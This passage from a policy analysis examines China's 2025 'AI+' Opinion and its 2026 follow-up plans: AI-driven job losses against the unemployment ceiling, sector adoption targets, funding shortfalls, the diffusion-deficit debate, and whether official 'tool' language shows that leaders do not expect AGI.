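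The policy promises career advice, training, job offers and help with starting a business to people who lose their jobs to AI. It also promises that those with unemployment insurance will receive their benefits in full and on time. Both promises include the phrase 按规定, "according to the rules", so they mostly cover help for which people could already qualify. The policy creates no new benefit and has no budget.

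The council also wants a special survey of how AI affects employment, including how far AI has spread and which jobs it creates or replaces. The survey could eventually supply some of the data that the adoption targets lack. The request for it suggests that the government does not yet know how many jobs AI has eliminated.

### How many lost jobs could China absorb?

The government gives no estimate of job losses, so one can only calculate how many its other targets would allow. In September 2026 the unemployment rate was 5.2 percent, 0.3 points below the Plan's ceiling. Since China has roughly 470 million urban workers, about 1.5 million more people could be unemployed at any one time without exceeding that ceiling.

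The number of people who could lose their jobs to AI within that limit depends on how quickly they find new ones. If each needed six months, 3 million people a year could lose their jobs without pushing unemployment above the ceiling. That would be 15 million over five years, or about 3 percent of urban workers. If each needed a year, half as many could lose their jobs.

This calculation is rough. Unemployment from other causes could fall, leaving more room under the ceiling for job losses from AI. AI could also damage many careers without raising the unemployment rate, because a laid-off accountant who starts delivering food counts as employed. But no reasonable change in the assumptions makes the ceiling compatible with AI quickly taking over a large part of office work. If 10 percent of urban workers lost their jobs in one year and needed six months to find new ones, unemployment would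 rise by about 5 percentage points.

The government's training programmes are of a similar size. In 2025 it subsidised more than 11 million training places, according to Huanqiu. That would be more than enough for 3 million displaced workers a year, if courses could retrain a translator as a robot technician. But the programmes also have to serve young people, migrant workers and everyone else who needs training.

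Official job creation figures are larger but less useful, because they do not subtract people who are laid off. They could stay high even while AI was destroying many jobs. China reported 12.67 million new urban jobs in 2025, and Qiu Chaoyi cites this number in a January 2026 commentary as a sign of how well the economy still creates work. He expects AI to take over some standardised and entry-level jobs but points out that steam engines and assembly lines did not cause mass unemployment.

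Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, one of China's best-known labour economists, is less confident. Cai (2025) warns that AI may create fewer jobs than it destroys, and that the new jobs may come later than the losses. He wants the state to steer developers away from replacing workers. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, he also calls for better welfare and for reform of household registration, which ties many public services to a person's official home. Migrant workers who lose factory jobs often have the weakest claim to help in the city where they worked. The October policy encourages more gig workers to join the urban pension system but does not mention household registration.

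All this suggests that the government has prepared for moderate job losses spread over several years. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, told China Daily that companies take time to adopt new AI capabilities, which gives policymakers room to prepare, according to a summary by the Egyptian site Sada El-Balad. The October measures rely on this delay. Advance notice and retraining make sense if a bank replaces its call centre over two years, but they would do little if AI could suddenly take over most of the bank's other work as well.

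The State Council has not ruled out larger job losses than its published measures assume. In the last of the 18 tasks, it adds AI to the risks covered by its system for preventing mass unemployment and tells officials to draw up contingency plans. These plans may assume far greater losses, and the government would have good reason not to publish such numbers, since they could frighten workers. The subject received a few lines in the Opinion and its own document 14 months later, which shows that officials have become more worried about AI and jobs. With youth unemployment at 18 percent, their worry could have grown without any change in how capable they expect AI to be.

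## How is AI+ being carried out, and is it working?

The State Council left most of the details of AI+ to the ministries, which began publishing plans for their sectors in September 2025. Four of these plans cover energy, manufacturing, education and software.

| Sector | Date and issuer | Main numerical goals |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | September 2025; NDRC and National Energy Administration | By 2027: at least 5 specialised large models, at least 10 demonstration projects, 100 typical uses, 100 technical standards |
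| Manufacturing | Dated 25 December 2025, published 7 January 2026; industry ministry and seven other bodies | By 2027: 3 to 5 general-purpose models in deep use, 1,000 industrial agents, 100 datasets, 500 typical uses |
| Education | After the Opinion, which it cites; central government | None among its aims for 2030 |
| Software | September 2026; industry ministry | By 2028: AI coding tools extended to over 20,000 major software firms, 100 benchmark uses of agents, at least 5 open-source projects |

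In CSET's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025), energy officials want power companies to use AI to predict equipment failures and to match wind and solar power with demand. They also want machines to take over dangerous work in coal mines and on offshore rigs. The second stage of the industry ministry's software plan calls for AI upgrades across critical software systems by 2030, according to *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (闫, 2026). Education officials expect a "systemic transformation" of teaching and research by 2030 but set no numerical target for it. CSET's *“AI + Education” Action Plan* lists uses ranging from deciding where to build schools to monitoring teachers and students in class.

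None of these headline goals uses the Opinion's penetration rate. Most count things that a ministry can commission or certify, such as models, datasets and standards. The industry ministry could meet its goal of 1,000 agents with software that restocks screws or software that runs whole production lines. Officials also promise in the manufacturing plan to develop indicators for monitoring and evaluating the use of AI, so they presumably had no good ones when they set the goals.

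### How officials promote AI

The most visible part of AI+ is the pilot bases that the Opinion called for. China has more than 30 national ones, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). The people running a base try out a system, fix what goes wrong and turn the result into a standard. The next factory can then copy a working system without repeating the same mistakes.

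The manufacturing plan also encourages local governments to issue "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", according to CSET's translation. A small company making car parts could use these to pay for computing time or access to a model. It would still need someone to connect the model to old machines and clean up years of inconsistent records. That work often costs more than the model, and it isn't clear that the vouchers would cover it.

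State-owned enterprises can supply places to use AI, which are more useful than money. Officials call these places "scenarios" (场景), and opening a scenario means letting outside companies try their products there. The General Office of the State Council issued guidance on this in November 2025, and the NDRC followed with a first list of 136 projects in October 2026. One of them opens more than 2,800 mines to suppliers of sensors, cloud computing and driverless vehicles. The NDRC also wants large companies to publish lists of the technologies they hope to test, so that smaller private firms can take part.

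The government's language towards state firms is softer than an order. The manufacturing plan encourages them to go first, and the NDRC, the State Council's planning agency, said in May 2026 that it would keep pushing them to open valuable scenarios. But the Party and the State Council appoint the heads of the central state firms, who therefore probably take such encouragement seriously.

The manufacturing plan relies on existing procurement policies that favour the first machine, batch or software version of a new product. These help because buyers are often reluctant to be the first customer for an unproven system.

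Officials have been busiest setting standards and introducing AI suppliers to manufacturers. *Chinese AI firms top 6,000 in 2025* (Evelyn, 2026) reports that ministries and industry bodies issued more than 40 key AI standards in 2025. By October 2026 the industry ministry put the number at nearly 200, though this seems to include standards still in development. The ministry had also held almost 30 matchmaking events, which it said had matched more than 5,000 companies, according to *企业微信接入WorkBuddy，谷歌称量子计算取得新突破* (天极网, 2026). It didn't say how many of those companies bought anything.

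### From Beijing to Jinan

Industrial software illustrates how instructions from Beijing reach companies. Engineers use it to design parts, control machines and manage factory orders. In the manufacturing plan, the eight bodies called for the "deep integration" of AI with this software and for national pilot bases in important branches of manufacturing.

Jinan, the capital of Shandong province, had a reason to respond, since it and the port city of Qingdao together form one of 18 national pilot zones for AI applications. In Jinan's high-tech zone, Inspur Yunzhou, which runs an internet platform for factories, is building the national pilot base for industrial software. The State Council's planning agency is still adding such bases, and one for home appliances started up in Qingdao in October 2026.

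Inspur Yunzhou plans 20 demonstration uses that other companies can copy. Shang Guangyong, the base's technical lead, told Xinhua that he wants Chinese industrial software to go from "usable" to "easy to use and intelligent". He hopes to fix problems such as software that is hard to upgrade and developers who know too little about factories. China would want to fix these even without AI, so some of what officials count as AI+ is ordinary software improvement.

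The base was still under construction in December 2026, eleven months after the manufacturing plan came out. It is too early to know whether factories that use its software will produce more.

### What a steelworks gained

Some factories do have results. In an appendix to the manufacturing plan, the ministries ask steelmakers for models and agents that monitor equipment, adjust production, predict steel quality, trace defects and schedule orders. Nanjing Iron and Steel already does much of this. It uses 165 models on its production lines and credits its digital systems with more than 500 million yuan (about $72 million) in savings and extra earnings, according to 世界新聞網's *AI領航… 中國累計建4.3萬智能工廠 樹立轉型標竿*. It delivers 98.5 percent of orders on time and keeps only five days of raw materials in stock, which ties up less money.

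The steelworks was one of 15 "leading" smart factories that the industry ministry presented at a conference in 2025, before it published the manufacturing plan. So the plan cannot have caused these gains, although it may help other steelmakers achieve similar ones.

The ministry says that the changes at the 15 factories raised productivity by 29 percent on average and cut defects by 47 percent. But officials chose these factories as the best in the country. The factories also installed sensors and new machines along with AI, and the ministry doesn't separate their effects from those of AI. Evelyn reports a vice minister's claim that a visual inspection system raised output per person at one appliance maker by 275 percent. That would nearly quadruple each worker's output, so the figure presumably covers only the people who inspect the products.

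### The first year

The NDRC gave its fullest public account of AI+ at a press conference on 3 November 2026. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of its innovation department, said AI was moving from isolated pilots to coordinated use across research, production and distribution. China now had more than 56,000 smart factories, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：强化对 AI 就业替代风险监测预警*, up 28 percent from about 43,700 in the industry ministry's count for 2025. But four in five of those counted in 2025 had only the lowest of the ministry's four grades.

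Wang also described AI agents that check contracts, fill in customs declarations and assess insurance claims. The NDRC will prioritize using AI for work that is dangerous, dirty, tiring, tedious or difficult, starting with mining, work at heights and disaster relief. It also plans to monitor the risk of AI replacing workers and to discourage emotional dependence on AI. More than 14 months after the Opinion, Wang was still promising detailed plans for key industries and a guide to classifying uses of AI.

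Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, was more cautious in China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). He said the main obstacles to large-scale use in manufacturing were the need for very reliable systems and good data, the differences between production lines, and costs that are often too high, rather than the limits of large models. A furnace controller that made an error one time in fifty would be dangerous, even though a chatbot with the same error rate may still be useful to an office worker.

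Premier Li Qiang's cabinet heard a progress report on AI+ on 16 October, the closest thing to an official first-year review. The cabinet called AI a "key variable" for the country's future and told officials to let practical uses drive innovation, according to Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*. The article contains no adoption figures or assessment of what had failed.

Government agencies also give very different impressions of how far AI has spread. The NDRC puts penetration in "key industries" at over 80 percent, while the industry ministry says that more than 30 percent of larger manufacturers use AI, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The NDRC's figure might be the share of industries where at least some firms use AI, which would be much easier to raise than the share of firms using it. Neither agency's figure shows progress in the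 second half of 2026. 經濟通's *發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%* (2026) reported the 80 percent figure in July, and the same month Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) reported over 30 percent for large and medium-sized enterprises. The true rates may still have risen, since "over 30 percent" could mean 31 or 39 and the ministry may have changed which firms it counts.

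The ministry's figure also gives a clue to what the Opinion's undefined targets measure. In the Chinese report, 央视新闻's *6600家、超1.2万亿元！我国人工智能产业规模迈上新台阶* (2026), the official calls the share of manufacturers 普及率, the same word the Opinion uses. The Opinion is therefore less likely to mean a share of people, which is what the word means in China's 5G targets. If the 70 percent target applied to larger manufacturers, their rate would have to roughly double by the end of 2027.

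### Is there enough money?

Sheehan weighed the cases for and against AI+ in September 2025 and sided mostly against it. Campaigns like this used to work because local governments had money to spend and investors rushed to follow them. He doubts that either is still true. Local governments have lost much of their income from land sales. He cites estimates from the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that government revenue fell from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to 19 percent in 2025. Some local governments had stopped paying employees and contractors or were inventing fines to raise cash.

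Private investment in Chinese AI companies had also fallen, from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, by Sheehan's figures. It was $5.7 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2025. He blames a weak venture capital industry and years of erratic policy that made investors wary of government enthusiasm.

Singer made a similar argument the same month. He writes that during the internet boom, Chinese startups' share of global investment in AI startups jumped from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. In early 2025, venture funding for Chinese AI startups had fallen by nearly half from a year earlier. Singer's and Sheehan's figures both show funding falling, but Singer's total of $4.7 billion for the second quarter alone is hard to reconcile with Sheehan's $5.7 billion for eight months unless Singer's figure covers more than AI.

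Singer thinks patient investors matter more for AI than they did for the internet. Food delivery apps already worked when investors funded them, and the companies mostly needed money to find customers and build delivery networks. Fitting AI to a hospital's records, routines and legal duties may take months or years of development. He expects most projects to stall before that work is done unless investors are willing to wait.

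Sheehan himself replies that richer places such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong can still pay for experiments, and that companies elsewhere can copy whatever works. He adds that a clear signal from China's leaders might bring back investors after an unusual run of bad years, which included a crackdown on technology companies, Covid lockdowns and slow approval of chatbots.

Spending on AI infrastructure has grown quickly since then. China had 2.8 times as much AI computing power in June 2026 as a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸發改委：AI相關行業保持30%以上的高增長*. At a State Council press conference in October, the statistics bureau said that investment in the first three quarters had risen by 58.7 percent in electronic circuits, 14.2 percent in chip manufacturing and 20.2 percent in information services. China has therefore invested in AI, although the two 2025 articles could be read as saying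 it would not.

But this money is mostly for building the things AI runs on. Singer's hospital needs someone to pay for a long, dull software project, and investment in circuit boards is little evidence that anyone will. The state has set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8.4 billion. The fund will presumably invest over several years, but its total is about the same as private investment in Chinese AI companies in 2024 alone, which was a bad year for such investment.

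These measures suggest that officials know money is short. A city can open a mine to outside firms, write a standard or hold a matchmaking event without spending much. The eight bodies behind the manufacturing plan mention the national fund but otherwise promise to coordinate "existing funding channels". By contrast, a Nanjing development zone put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund after the 2017 plan. Cheap measures may waste less money, but they also give companies less reason to take part.

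### Permission and data

Sheehan also sees two ways the Opinion could help without much money. He calls the first "policy as permission". Officials or managers who want to experiment with AI can point to the Opinion if an experiment fails, so they worry a little less about punishment.

In October 2026, the general offices of the Party and the State Council encouraged state firms to set up research reserves with separate accounts. Managers of state firms must normally preserve and increase the value of state assets, but this money would be exempt from that test. If a state steelmaker spent 20 million yuan from its reserve on a scheduling system that turned out to be useless, the loss would not count against its managers. However, the offices only encouraged this, and managers may wait to see what happens to the first colleague whose project fails.

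The other way is to release more data. The National Data Administration, part of the NDRC, is responsible for making data available as a factor of production, alongside land, labour and capital. Sheehan counts 33 mentions of data in the energy plan alone. He also thinks the Opinion may nudge judges towards letting AI companies train on copyrighted work.

Progress on data looks slower. In December 2026 a deputy head of the data administration said the administration had guided 106 organisations that lead the development of industry datasets, and 140 pilot organisations, in finding out what training data companies need. That is a sensible first step, but officials were still working out what to supply more than a year after the Opinion.

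### The diffusion deficit

Jeffrey Ding's doubts are older and concern more than money. In *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024), he argues that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it through the economy, a problem he has elsewhere called China's "diffusion deficit". He thinks spreading a general-purpose technology matters more in the long run than producing it. In his account, the United States overtook Britain and Germany before the First World War because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across almost every industry, even though it did not dominate the newest sectors, such as chemicals.

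Most of Ding's evidence is about earlier digital technologies. In 2018, over 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate. In 2020, fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their business. China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and its labour ministry estimated a shortage of 5 million. Censorship and data rules are also obstacles, because a company that must control what its chatbot says about politics will be slower to release it.

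Sheehan disagrees with Ding about the past, and thinks China has done "a pretty amazing job" over about twenty years of using the spread of technology to climb into more advanced industries. The two are partly talking about different things. Ding accepts that China adopted mobile payments and high-speed rail very quickly, and his complaint is mainly about factories and small businesses. AI+ covers both kinds of adoption, so Chinese consumers could adopt AI assistants very quickly while small manufacturers hardly changed.

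Ding's figures are old, and some predate ChatGPT, but recent evidence mostly supports him about industry. The obstacles Yang Chao listed in November 2026 resemble those in a 2023 report by the Chinese outlet Leiphone that Ding quotes, such as the cost of adapting models to particular factories. The main difference is that Leiphone also complained of poor model performance in specific industrial uses, while Yang no longer sees the models as the main problem. Leiphone also said companies couldn't compare competing models, which the manufacturing plan addresses by calling for regular public rankings.

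The state firms that Beijing can most easily push into AI+ may not be the best at it. Sheehan describes them as short of technical talent and slow with new technology. Many rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025, but a few months later the newsletter ChinAI found this adoption "shallow, narrow, and slow". The NDRC will repeat this on a larger scale if opening 2,800 mines mostly leads state mining companies to announce trials.

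### Is China more productive?

Arcesati focuses more on whether companies produce more with AI than on whether they adopt it. She calls the leadership's attitude "techno-solutionist" because leaders expect AI to help with everything from ageing to climate change. She also notes that many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit, and that rigid government offices and state firms may find it hard to change how they work. For example, a tax office that buys an AI system but keeps the same manual approvals for every form will not become much faster.

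China's productivity record before AI+ was poor. According to figures Ding cites, total factor productivity grew 2.8 percent a year in the decade before the global financial crisis but only 0.7 percent a year in the decade after it. Another estimate shows it falling by 0.5 percent a year between 2010 and 2017. The internet spread rapidly in the decade after the crisis, so even a very successful technology campaign can leave national productivity weak.

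The statistics bureau credits AI+ with several gains in the first three quarters of 2026. Manufacturers of digital products contributed more than a third of industrial growth, output in software and information services rose by 10.4 percent, and larger retailers' sales of wearable devices rose by over 70 percent in value. Exports of electronic components grew by 70 percent. But a factory can sell more components because foreign companies are building data centres, without using any AI itself. Yang Chao likewise expects AI's short-term contribution to growth to depend on investment in computing infrastructure.

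Arcesati's question is still open. Individual factories have become more productive, but nobody has shown that AI+ has made Chinese industry as a whole more productive. A gain that broad would be a lot to expect after little more than a year, since companies usually pay for a new system well before they learn to use it properly. Sheehan expects plans like this one to have most of their effect within about two years, which for AI+ means by roughly August 2027. Even if AI were widely adopted, he would credit an economic recovery, cheaper technology or stubborn entrepreneurs rather than the plan.

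### What officials are putting first

The sector plans, pilot bases and project lists confirm that officials give high priority to using AI, especially in manufacturing, energy and mining. Officials have kept up this work for more than a year, with named projects and agencies that report on them, so the Opinion was more than symbolic.

They are also promoting computing infrastructure and basic research, as well as applications. In June 2026, the State Council called for building very large computing clusters faster and supporting companies' basic research and "frontier exploration". In March, the Plan had included only a promise to study the case for building such clusters. The manufacturing plan also provides for laboratories to work on brain-inspired intelligence and on world models, which are AI systems that learn how their surroundings behave. Officials see advanced AI as dangerous in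 the wrong hands. On the day the cabinet reviewed AI+, the commerce ministry proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some for large models and agents. According to Zaobao, the ministry warned that attackers could use these technologies against critical infrastructure and that "malicious entities" could threaten the security of humanity.

Whether AI+ succeeds won't be much evidence of how capable China's leaders expect AI to become, because success will depend largely on local budgets, factory data and investors' patience. Steelmakers with disorganized records would fail to adopt AI even if the drafters had expected AGI by 2030, and success with today's models wouldn't mean the drafters expected better ones. The results also come too late to show what officials believed in August 2025, although they may well change what officials believe when they write the next plan.

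## Why do many analysts conclude that Beijing expects a powerful tool?

Many analysts think the AI+ documents show that China's leaders expect AI to be a powerful input into production and do not expect AGI soon. Few of them set out the whole argument for this tool reading, but it goes roughly like this:

1. China's major plans reveal what its leaders give priority to.
2. The Opinion and the Plan direct scarce money, chips and official effort towards applications.
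3. They leave AGI out or give it half a sentence.
4. So the leaders put using AI ahead of building AGI.
5. So the leaders do not expect AGI soon.

The last step is the weak one, because it goes from what leaders put first to what they think will happen.

The evidence for the priority is fairly good. Zang, Ding and Li, in *The Quantitative Evaluation and Optimization Path of China's Artificial Intelligence Policies*, analysed national and provincial AI policies and found that they focus mostly on economic and social goals and give little attention to national security. The NDRC also issued a roadmap of funding and reforms to support the Opinion within three days of its release, according to Zhu, in *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap*. The claim about chips is weaker, because neither the Opinion nor the Plan divides chips between factories and research laboratories. Analysts are inferring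 that allocation from the general emphasis of the text.

### What the proponents claim

Trivium China argues that China is racing against ageing and slow growth, but it limits this claim to "headline national policies" and to the period "thus far". It also thinks China is very likely doing frontier AI research for military purposes. So its claim is about what AI+ is for, and it makes no forecast about AGI.

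Sheehan finds the choice of applications informative because it uses scarce resources. He describes the plan as using "the AI of today-ish" for the Party's goals. He also quotes a Chinese security scholar who wrote on WeChat that the next stage of generative AI is application scenarios, not AGI. But Sheehan says the plan may be "very far-sighted in how it sees AI transforming economies and societies", so he doesn't seem to think the drafters had modest expectations.

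Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire call China's strategy "diffusion-forward" in an April 2026 working paper, which the HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* summarises. They say China treats AI as an input into production rather than "as an end in itself". They also point to state investment. The state invests through more than 2,000 government funds, and the city of Liuzhou put 200 million yuan into the robot maker UBTECH to bring it into the local car industry. UBTECH's plant there reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. This investment supports the claim about priorities better than any count of words in a plan, although the same funds also pay for semiconductors, which an AGI laboratory would need too.

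The fourth version comes from a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2026. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* has a transcript. Gong Ke, who directs an institute on AI strategy at Nankai University, said that the Opinion does not mention AGI or chips. He attributed this to the government's greater emphasis on adoption, not to a failure to understand the importance of either.

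Gong is right that the Opinion doesn't mention AGI, but it does mention chips. Its task on computing power calls for "breakthrough innovation in AI chips" (State Council, 2025). Chips are still a good test of the argument from omission, because they get only part of a sentence in the Opinion, yet two months later the Party put them on its short list for "unconventional measures". Anyone who judged the leadership's interest in chips by their space in the Opinion would have badly underestimated it. The comparison is imperfect because the government has published a great deal about chips elsewhere and very little about AGI.

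The other panellists said less about AGI than summaries of the discussion suggest. Dowson Tong of the technology company Tencent said that people tend to imagine "one big supersystem" and call it AGI, but that in practice companies use many models for different purposes. He was talking about the present, and his company sells access to many models. When the moderator asked Yutong Zhang, president of the AI developer Moonshot, about the missing mention of AGI, she talked about the size of the Chinese market and the public's openness to new technology. Hisham Alrayes, who runs a financial group, contrasted China's aim of creating value across the economy with benefits for individual companies. None of the four said whether or when the leadership expects AGI.

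Even so, Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026), which has a cleaner transcript, says in its summary that the discussion revealed a "strategic pivot" from pursuing AGI to spreading AI, though nobody on the panel had described a pivot. Much of the confidence in the tool reading probably comes from people retelling a careful claim about what Beijing emphasizes as a claim about what it has given up or does not believe in.

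### From priority to expectation

Suppose a planner has 1 billion yuan to spend. Spending it on factory software would bring the country 3 billion yuan. AGI would bring 100 billion, but her money would raise the chance of getting it by only one percentage point, so the expected return is 1 billion. She would fund the factory software whether she thought the chance of AGI by 2030 was 5 percent, or 90 percent because companies will build it with or without her help.

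But if AGI were worth 1,000 billion yuan, the same one-point improvement would be worth 10 billion, and she should fund the laboratory. China's emphasis on applications is therefore evidence that its leaders don't hold all three of these beliefs: that AGI is near, that having it early is worth far more than anything else, and that state money would make a real difference to when China gets it. Leaders who held all three would probably have written different plans, but they might have written these if they rejected any one of them.

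They could doubt the value of state money, for example. Zhang told the Davos audience that Moonshot had built a model comparable to the best with 1 percent of the resources of leading laboratories. This is a company's claim about itself, so the exact figure is unreliable. But a leader who believed something like it might conclude that Chinese companies could keep up in frontier research without a national campaign, but that small factories would need one to adopt AI.

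### "Tool" as a rule

Senior Chinese officials call AI a tool, which looks like more direct evidence of what they expect. In July 2025, the month his cabinet approved the Opinion, Premier Li Qiang said that however technology changes, "it must remain a tool to be harnessed and controlled by humans", according to CTILS's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework*.

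When industry minister Li Lecheng spoke in March 2026 about keeping AI under people's control, he also said that people should use AI and that it should serve them (為人所用、為人服務、為人所控), according to the news outlet udn. At the same event he said that combining AI with manufacturing was compulsory, according to the Korean news service Newspim, and he promised to push brain-computer interfaces, self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots.

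Both men were stating a rule that AI must remain under human control. People don't make such a rule for ordinary tools like lathes, so this one suggests that officials can imagine an AI that would not stay under human control. The minister's three conditions also don't exclude AGI, since a system that could do nearly all cognitive work would meet them if it worked only when and how people told it to.

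In China Daily's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026), Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, says he wants AI to be a "super tool", or at most a "tool-like partner", and that it should not go beyond the boundaries of a tool. In the same interview, he describes a path from assistant to agent, then to humanoid systems, and eventually to superintelligence. He argues for keeping AI a tool because he thinks that, without proper constraints, it could come to surpass people. Li no longer holds the post, and his views may not be those of the leadership. But they show that a Chinese official can call AI a tool without sharing the expectation that analysts infer from such language.

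The premier returned to the subject in November 2026 at an internet conference in Wuzhen, where he said the internet was undergoing a "systemic leap" as it merged with AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for people-centered internet development amid AI advances* (2026). He also wanted people to stay in control of intelligent machines and not become "mere appendages of technology", according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026). The phrase about appendages recalls Marx and Engels, who wrote in 1848 that industry had made the worker an appendage of the machine.

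### Leaps and relations of production

Marx is more directly relevant to the main objection to the tool reading. In the Opinion's first sentence, the State Council says it wants AI to bring "revolutionary leaps for productive forces" and "profound transformations in the relations of production", which are larger changes than people usually expect from a tool.

In Marxist theory, productive forces are what a society uses to produce things, including workers and their skills, machines, materials and know-how. Relations of production are the arrangements under which people produce, above all who owns the machines, who gives the orders and who gets the proceeds. Marxists think that when productive forces change enough, the relations must eventually change too. For example, when weaving moved from cottages to steam-powered mills, many weavers who had owned their looms ended up working for wages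 in someone else's mill.

An insurer that uses AI agents to settle most claims has added to its productive forces. If the income that used to go to hundreds of claims staff now goes to whoever owns the agents, the relations of production have changed too. Zhang Jinming, a scholar of Marxism at Shandong University, argues more generally that AI changes how workers and the means of production are combined, and so leads to deep adjustments in the relations of production. China Electronics News (2025) likewise interprets the Opinion's goal for 2035 as new relations of production that suit "intelligent productive forces".

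The Chinese term for productive forces, 生产力, is also the everyday word for productivity. Trivium China translates the phrase as a "revolutionary leap in productivity", which suggests the ordinary economic sense. But the State Council paired the word with relations of production, so the drafters clearly meant the Marxist sense.

Taken literally, the sentence means that society will change how it organises work and ownership as much as it did in the industrial revolution. The measures in the Opinion are much smaller. Its provisions on property rights in data and on sharing revenue with the people who supply it come closest to creating new relations of production. It does not propose new owners for factories or a new way to divide the income from AI agents.

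### Did Internet+ promise as much?

The State Council opened its 2015 Internet+ document with a similar preamble, so the preamble to its AI+ document may be standard rhetoric rather than a sign of what leaders expect.

| | Internet+ preamble (2015) | AI+ preamble (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Raise the innovation and productivity of the real economy | Revolutionary leaps for productive forces |
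| Organisation | Organisational change | Profound transformations in the relations of production |
| Reach | All areas of the economy and society | Humanity's ways of producing and living |
| Outcome | A new form of development with the internet as infrastructure | A new form of intelligent economy and intelligent society |
| Praise for the technology | "Unlimited potential", an "irresistible" trend of the times | None |

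The 2015 text is at least as enthusiastic about its technology, but the gains it describes are more modest. They are technical progress, efficiency and organisational change, which any new business software is supposed to bring. The text also uses the word 生产力, but only as something to raise, and its preamble doesn't mention relations of production. The sentence about revolutionary leaps is therefore not standard language that the State Council uses for every technology.

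But official language had also become grander in the meantime. Months before the Opinion, an essay on the site Laoyaoba, online by April 2025, described AI as a resource for an "overall leap" in productive forces. Xi's phrase "new quality productive forces" had given drafters a reason to write about productive forces, whatever the topic.

The NDRC's explainer has the same problem. In it, the agency promises to turn AI from a technical tool into a "core engine", which it wants to restructure the factors of production, reshape industrial paradigms and reorganise value chains. A drafter could write this about the latest technology without having a considered theory of what it will do. A textbook from Tsinghua University Press calls the digital economy a key force for reorganising the world's resources, reshaping the structure of the global economy and changing global competition, and Zhang Jinming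 uses almost the same three phrases about the age of AI.

The explainer says AI+ can change how China raises total factor productivity, which is an ordinary economic goal. According to 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site, the NDRC also said that AI is moving from experiments to creating value and is causing profound change throughout the economy and society. The agency was describing AI as it was in 2025, so it evidently thought systems of roughly that kind could bring profound change. It did not mention AGI as a condition.

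So the grand language is moderate evidence that the drafters expected more from AI than their predecessors had expected from the internet. It is very weak evidence about whether they expected AGI, because someone who expected AGI and someone who expected very good industrial software could both have written the preamble.

### Electricity was a tool too

A tool can transform society, as electricity did, so the objection from the preamble does not hold. An electric motor has no aims and stops when someone turns it off, but electricity changed where people could live, when they could work and what factories could make.

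Chinese writers often compare AI to earlier transformative technologies. *A vision for AI development* (2026), in the state magazine Beijing Review, places AI after steam power, electricity and the internet in a series of technological revolutions. *Exploring New Frontiers in Industrial Development with "AI Plus"* (2025), in Economic Information Daily, calls AI a general-purpose technology of "revolutionary significance" and then discusses manufacturing. A short March 2024 article in China Electronics News called AI both a "production tool" and an innovation that could have a disruptive effect on human life. Calling AI a tool is consistent with expecting it to have revolutionary effects, and these writers seem to treat the two ideas as compatible.

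Steam also illustrates why a government that sees AI as a general-purpose technology has reason to focus on adoption. Xiang, Zhang and Wu, computer scientists at Zhejiang University, point out that after James Watt improved the steam engine, it took nearly a century for steam to combine fully with textiles, transport and metalworking. They conclude that a general-purpose technology is never a complete solution by itself.

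The word "tool" can refer to three separate questions, and analysts often answer one with evidence about another. The first is whether people will control AI, and Chinese officials say firmly that they must. The second is how much AI will change the economy. Officials promise a great deal of change in the official texts, and they seem sincere about at least some of it. The third is whether a single system will be able to do nearly everything a person can. The tool reading is mostly about this third question, which the Opinion does not address and the Plan covers very little.

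Xi's own language is compatible with all of this. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, he said that human wisdom and international consensus should guide AI so that it becomes a "mighty force" for human well-being, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026). That description could fit a technology like electricity, or AGI that follows human instructions.

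### Is near-universal use of agents a modest forecast?

Defenders of the tool reading could still say that a plan to spread today's agents is modest, despite its grand preamble. That depends on what the agents do. Gong Ke said that professors and students at his university use about a thousand different agents to help with their studies. If most of these answer questions about course material, a country where 90% of people used similar agents would be more convenient to live in but not very different.

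Other agents can already do far more. At the Wuzhen conference in November 2026, the security company Qi-Anxin said that advanced AI models can find a weakness in a network and turn it into a working attack in hours instead of months, according to The Standard. Qi-Anxin sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in alarming people. Hacking also suits AI unusually well because a program can test at once whether an attack works, so there is little reason to expect the same speed-up in nursing or bridge-building. But even if the claim holds only for some kinds of weakness, a hospital IT department that installs security updates once a month would have to find and fix serious flaws within a day, and would probably need its own agents to do it.

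The forecast is for modest improvements in AI but large effects. If every firm and office in China had the best agents of late 2026 and used them well, the country could change a great deal without AGI.

The drafters had not seen these systems when they set the targets in August 2025, and they did not tie the targets to the abilities of that year's agents. "New-generation" agents in 2030 will be whatever developers are selling by then, so officials can keep the same target and the word "tool" while the systems become much more capable.

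## Would leaders who expected AGI have written different documents?

The argument that leaders expect a tool relies heavily on what the AI+ documents leave out. These omissions are informative only if leaders who expected AGI would probably have included what is missing, and there are reasons to doubt that. Economic plans are instructions for officials, and provincial officials can deploy AI but not build AGI. Leaders who expected AGI might also have wanted to hide their work on it, or might have had too few advanced chips to make it a national goal.

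### What other governments write

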